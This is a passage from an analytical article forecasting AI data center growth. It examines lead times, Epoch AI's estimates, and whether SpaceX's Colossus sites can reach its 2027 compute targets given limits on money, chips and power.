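| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

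Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, but later in the same article it used eight months as its central figure and called four months plausible. As an example, it estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold each year. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

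The length of that delay depends heavily on whether investors wait for the results of one round of investment before funding the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 tenfold steps. If longer lead times only postponed the opening date, they would add about 1.8 years and the cluster would arrive in 2032 or 2033. Epoch AI gets a delay of about five years by letting the delays accumulate, which makes sense if investors do have to wait.

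Evidence from 2026 supports the idea that larger projects take longer. The three campuses that have reached 1 GW of facility power took 1.1 to 2.4 years from the first visible work, which is close to the two to three years in the table once some planning time is added. Even xAI needed 271 to 341 days longer to bring Colossus 2 to its June 2026 computing capacity, which was 11 times that of Colossus 1 in September 2024. That is 0.7 to 0.9 years for each tenfold increase, within the range of Epoch AI's two central figures. Two sites are not much evidence, but they suggest that xAI shortened the lead time at every size without changing how quickly it rises with size.

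The assumption about investors has held up less well. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count 10 GW of new data center contracts that Microsoft signed in roughly the first seven months of 2026, mostly for capacity due in late 2027 and 2028. SpaceX plans to add several times its present capacity before most of the existing capacity has operated for a year. Both companies are committing to the next step without waiting for the full results of the last one.

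### Growth since 2024

The largest AI data centers have so far kept growing with no sign of a slowdown. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had grown 3.3-fold per year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The estimate is imprecise because few sites have held the record. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates within their margins of error, 90 percent of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold per year.

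The record for IT power has doubled every 10 months, or grown 2.3-fold per year, according to a September finding that Epoch AI summarizes. That is slower than the growth in computing capacity. The difference comes from more efficient chips, which account for about 30 percent of the growth in capacity on a logarithmic scale. Faster construction could have affected only the other 70 percent.

xAI held the record from September 2024 to June 2025, but leaving out both of its sites, including Colossus 1, barely changes the trend. Without them, on Epoch AI's June figures, the record would have risen from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in August 2024 to 760,000 at Meta Prometheus in May 2026, or about 3.5-fold per year.

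A single site is also a small part of the industry. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June 2026, about 5.5 percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, reports that the industry's compute capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Most of that period came before Colossus 1 opened.

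The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted could still come. Companies committed to most of the record-setting sites before 2026, when the sums involved were smaller. Epoch AI's June projections show no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a jump to 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028. Growth from Colossus 1 to Hyperion would average 3.0-fold per year, slightly below the rate so far. That difference could easily be noise, but delays at the planned sites would make the slowdown larger.

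### SpaceX's targets for 2027

SpaceX is now trying to turn its short build times into high throughput. The table gives its nameplate compute, which counts installed GPUs but not cooling. The figures come from Cape Fear Advisors and from Bavto (2026), who compiled the company's statements.

| Date | Nameplate compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | 0.4 GW | Reported |
| September 30, 2025 | 0.6 GW | Reported |
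| March 31, 2026 | 1.0 GW | Reported |
| June 30, 2026 | 1.4 GW | Reported |
| September 30, 2026 | 1.7 GW | Reported |
| End of 2026 | 2.5 to 3 GW | Target |
| End of 2027 | At least 13 GW | Target |

In August 2026, Musk said that SpaceX would have closer to 10 GW than 5 GW by the end of 2027. On October 20 he said he was "highly confident" of adding 10 GW during 2027, and that a total below 13 GW would surprise him. The October figures describe the same plan, because SpaceX expects to start 2027 with up to 3 GW. A separate figure of 20 GW refers to power and cooling, which SpaceX installs before its chips. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports that Musk expected to get close to 15 GW of power and cooling even with delays.

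SpaceX's capacity doubled about every seven months between June 2025 and September 2026. At that rate, it would have about 7 GW at the end of 2027. To reach 13 GW by then, its capacity would have to double every five months.

Supporters of the target base their case on how fast SpaceX builds. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that on November 3 the company had 3.6 GW under construction, and that they had identified more than 9 GW of capacity in total. Some of the new sites are at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket campus in Texas. They say a new building in Memphis called MiniHard took about five months to build, and they expect another, just across the state line, to take about four.

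Build times that short make the target at least arithmetically possible. The next table applies the throughput formula to the 3.6 GW and gives the latest date a project could start and still open by the end of 2027.

| Assumed build time | Basis | Average completion rate | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 months | Knuhtsen and colleagues' figures for new buildings | 8.6 to 10.8 GW per year | End of July to end of August 2027 |
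| 192 to 233 days | First cluster at Colossus 2, from first visible work | 5.6 to 6.8 GW per year | May 12 to June 22, 2027 |
| 402 to 472 days | Colossus 2, from first visible work to 1 GW | 2.8 to 3.3 GW per year | September 15 to November 24, 2026 |

Even in the most favorable case, SpaceX can sustain about 10 GW per year only by replacing each finished project with a new one. It would finish the 3.6 GW under construction by early April, and some of that will probably count toward the 2026 target. SpaceX therefore has to start at least 6.4 GW by next summer.

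The build times of four and five months may also leave out part of the work. MiniHard appears to be the third building at Colossus 2. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted its build time from the start of vertical construction in March, and expected it to reach 450 to 500 MW after about five months. Epoch AI did not add the latest 300 MW to its estimate for the site until November. If that 300 MW was in MiniHard, the building took seven to nine months from the start of vertical construction and had less capacity than expected. If SpaceX took that long to complete its 3.6 GW, it would be adding 4.8 to 6.2 GW per year.

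### Cash, chips and power

Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX would have to spend at least $225 billion on computing in 2027 to reach 13 GW. At Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' price of $50 billion per gigawatt, it would have to spend about $500 billion. SpaceX had $100 billion of cash and marketable securities in August, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The Information reported that SpaceX used up $16 billion of cash in the second quarter and had revenue of $7.8 billion.

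SpaceX's finances have since improved. *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion and an operating profit of $2.8 billion. The company also plans capital spending of $35 to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, about twice the third-quarter figure. Even four quarters at that level would total at most $160 billion.

Revenue from computing is unlikely to fill the gap by itself. Growing from 2.5 or 3 GW to 13 GW in a year requires a growth rate of 1.5 to 1.6. With four-month builds, the reinvestment formula gives an *a* of 2.4 to 2.9, so each gigawatt would have to pay for more than two others every year. At a rental price of $50 billion per gigawatt per year, a new gigawatt could cost no more than $17 to $21 billion, which is below Cape Fear Advisors' lowest estimate. SpaceX therefore needs outside money. Eliahou Ontiveros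 and colleagues expect Nvidia to provide some of it by letting SpaceX pay for chips later.

Lenders may worry that SpaceX's largest customers can leave on 90 days' notice. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it makes it easy for a company such as Microsoft to sign. Beyond The Hype (2026), in *SpaceX Tesla AI Buildout Looking Super Risky*, sees it as the plan's main weakness and predicts that Google will soon cancel and Anthropic will follow in 2027. That prediction is speculative, but even if a cluster pays for itself in exactly a year, a customer who can leave after three months has guaranteed only about a quarter of its cost.

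Chips could be just as hard to obtain. The August target alone could require more than two million of Nvidia's coming Rubin GPUs, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX's purchases in 2027 would equal 29 to 58 percent of Nvidia's current annualized revenue, compared with 16 percent for Nvidia's largest direct customer now. Musk told investors that SpaceX would get "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs, but he described this as an understanding, and Fortune does not mention a contract.

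On the October call, SpaceX said it was bringing about 200,000 GB300 processors online per month. Cape Fear Advisors puts the rate at 200,000 to 220,000 processors, or 0.28 to 0.44 GW, per month. If SpaceX kept this up throughout 2027, it would add 3.4 to 5.3 GW and finish the year with about 6 to 8 GW. That range includes the 7 GW implied by the company's past growth rate. Sustaining this monthly rate would already be a large acceleration, since SpaceX added only 0.3 GW in the entire third quarter.

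Power also constrains growth. Knuhtsen and colleagues count just over 8 GW of generation under Musk's control, less than the data center capacity they have identified, and say that SpaceX often finds power for a site after construction has begun. SpaceX expanded its Southaven plant quickly, adding about 0.7 GW between February and July 2026, although a court could still order it to switch off some of the turbines. It would need several plants growing at that pace to supply another 10 GW of computers and their cooling.

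For the end of 2027, 6 to 8 GW is therefore a better central forecast than 13 GW. That would still be four to five times what SpaceX had in September 2026. Reaching 13 GW would be strong evidence that fast construction can produce high throughput at one company, but weaker evidence about the industry, because many of SpaceX's chips would otherwise have gone to Nvidia's other customers.

### Doubling Colossus 2 in 30 days

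Musk has also made a forecast that outsiders can check much sooner. On December 6, 2026, he wrote that the IT power of Colossus 2 would double in about 30 days, according to *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a report by the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of 1,246 MW would bring the site to about 2.5 GW in early January 2027, while Epoch AI projected 1,776 MW for March 2027.

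Musk's forecast requires 1,246 MW of additional IT power, or about 42 MW per day. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the GB300 chips already at the site, each GPU uses about 2.1 kW of IT power, so SpaceX would have to start around 600,000 more. At 200,000 to 220,000 a month, that would take nearly three months even if every new chip went to Colossus 2. At that rate, the site would have about 1.7 GW in early January and would not double until around the beginning of March.

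The forecast could come true if SpaceX has already installed most of the chips and is waiting for electricity. Alternatively, Musk may mean that the site will have enough power and cooling for 2.5 GW of computers, whether or not the chips are running. The figure is consistent with SpaceX's company-wide target of 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of 2026. But Musk's last two forecasts for the size of this site came true late.

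Epoch AI's projection may be too low. By late November, Colossus 2 had already added half of the extra capacity that Epoch AI had projected in August for February 2027. The total seems most likely to fall between Epoch AI's forecast and Musk's, and to reach Musk's figure in the spring instead of January.

### How forecasters have used Colossus

In 2025, Epoch AI expected lead times to rise overall, but it cited Colossus 1 as evidence that a determined company could shorten them. Colossus 1 took 122 days, compared with the typical two years for a project of that scale. This was a reasonable use of a single unusual project, although the comparison overstated the advantage because xAI started with an existing building. Later projects have repeated that speed, so Colossus 1 is less of an exception than Epoch AI thought, but they have not shown that a gigawatt can be built as quickly as 100 MW.

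Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, citing "122 days to build Colossus 1's 300MW" as a reason to believe that SpaceX can reach 10 GW. But the 122 days apply only to the first 100,000 chips, with about 139 MW of IT power, so 300 MW is more than twice the capacity built in that time. Even a correct figure would be evidence only about how long one project took. They recognize that 10 GW in a year will be "a different story" and will require SpaceX to search the country for suitable land. Their list of sites and turbine suppliers is better evidence, because it bears on how many projects SpaceX can run at once.

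Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* repeats SemiAnalysis's later case and presents the growth of the two Colossus sites as proof of progress. That growth shows that SpaceX can expand a site quickly, but not whether it can get enough chips, money and power to meet the target. The company added 1.1 GW in the year to September 2026, and the target requires about nine times as much in 2027.

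### What a forecaster should change

The records justify a much shorter minimum lead time in forecasts. xAI built a cluster in five to six months after suppliers had quoted 18 to 24 months, and it later reached a gigawatt of facility power in 13 to 15.5 months. Forecasters should allow for times this short when a company already has chips on order, a large building and its own generators.

A shorter minimum build time also makes satellite images less useful for long-range forecasts. If every large site took two years to build, a forecaster could look at today's construction and rule out any other large site for two years. But if some take six months, a site with no visible work today could be running six months from now. The projection that no site will greatly exceed Colossus 2 until late 2027 is therefore less certain than it would be if builds took longer.

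The industry's growth rate needs much less adjustment. Suppose that companies building a tenth of all capacity each save seven months, and that the capacity companies start building doubles every 10 months. Those companies would have 62 percent more capacity than otherwise, so the industry would have about 6 percent more, provided that the extra chips would not otherwise have gone to other companies. The industry would reach any given capacity less than a month sooner. Changes in chip production, power supply and investment could easily have a larger effect on the trend.
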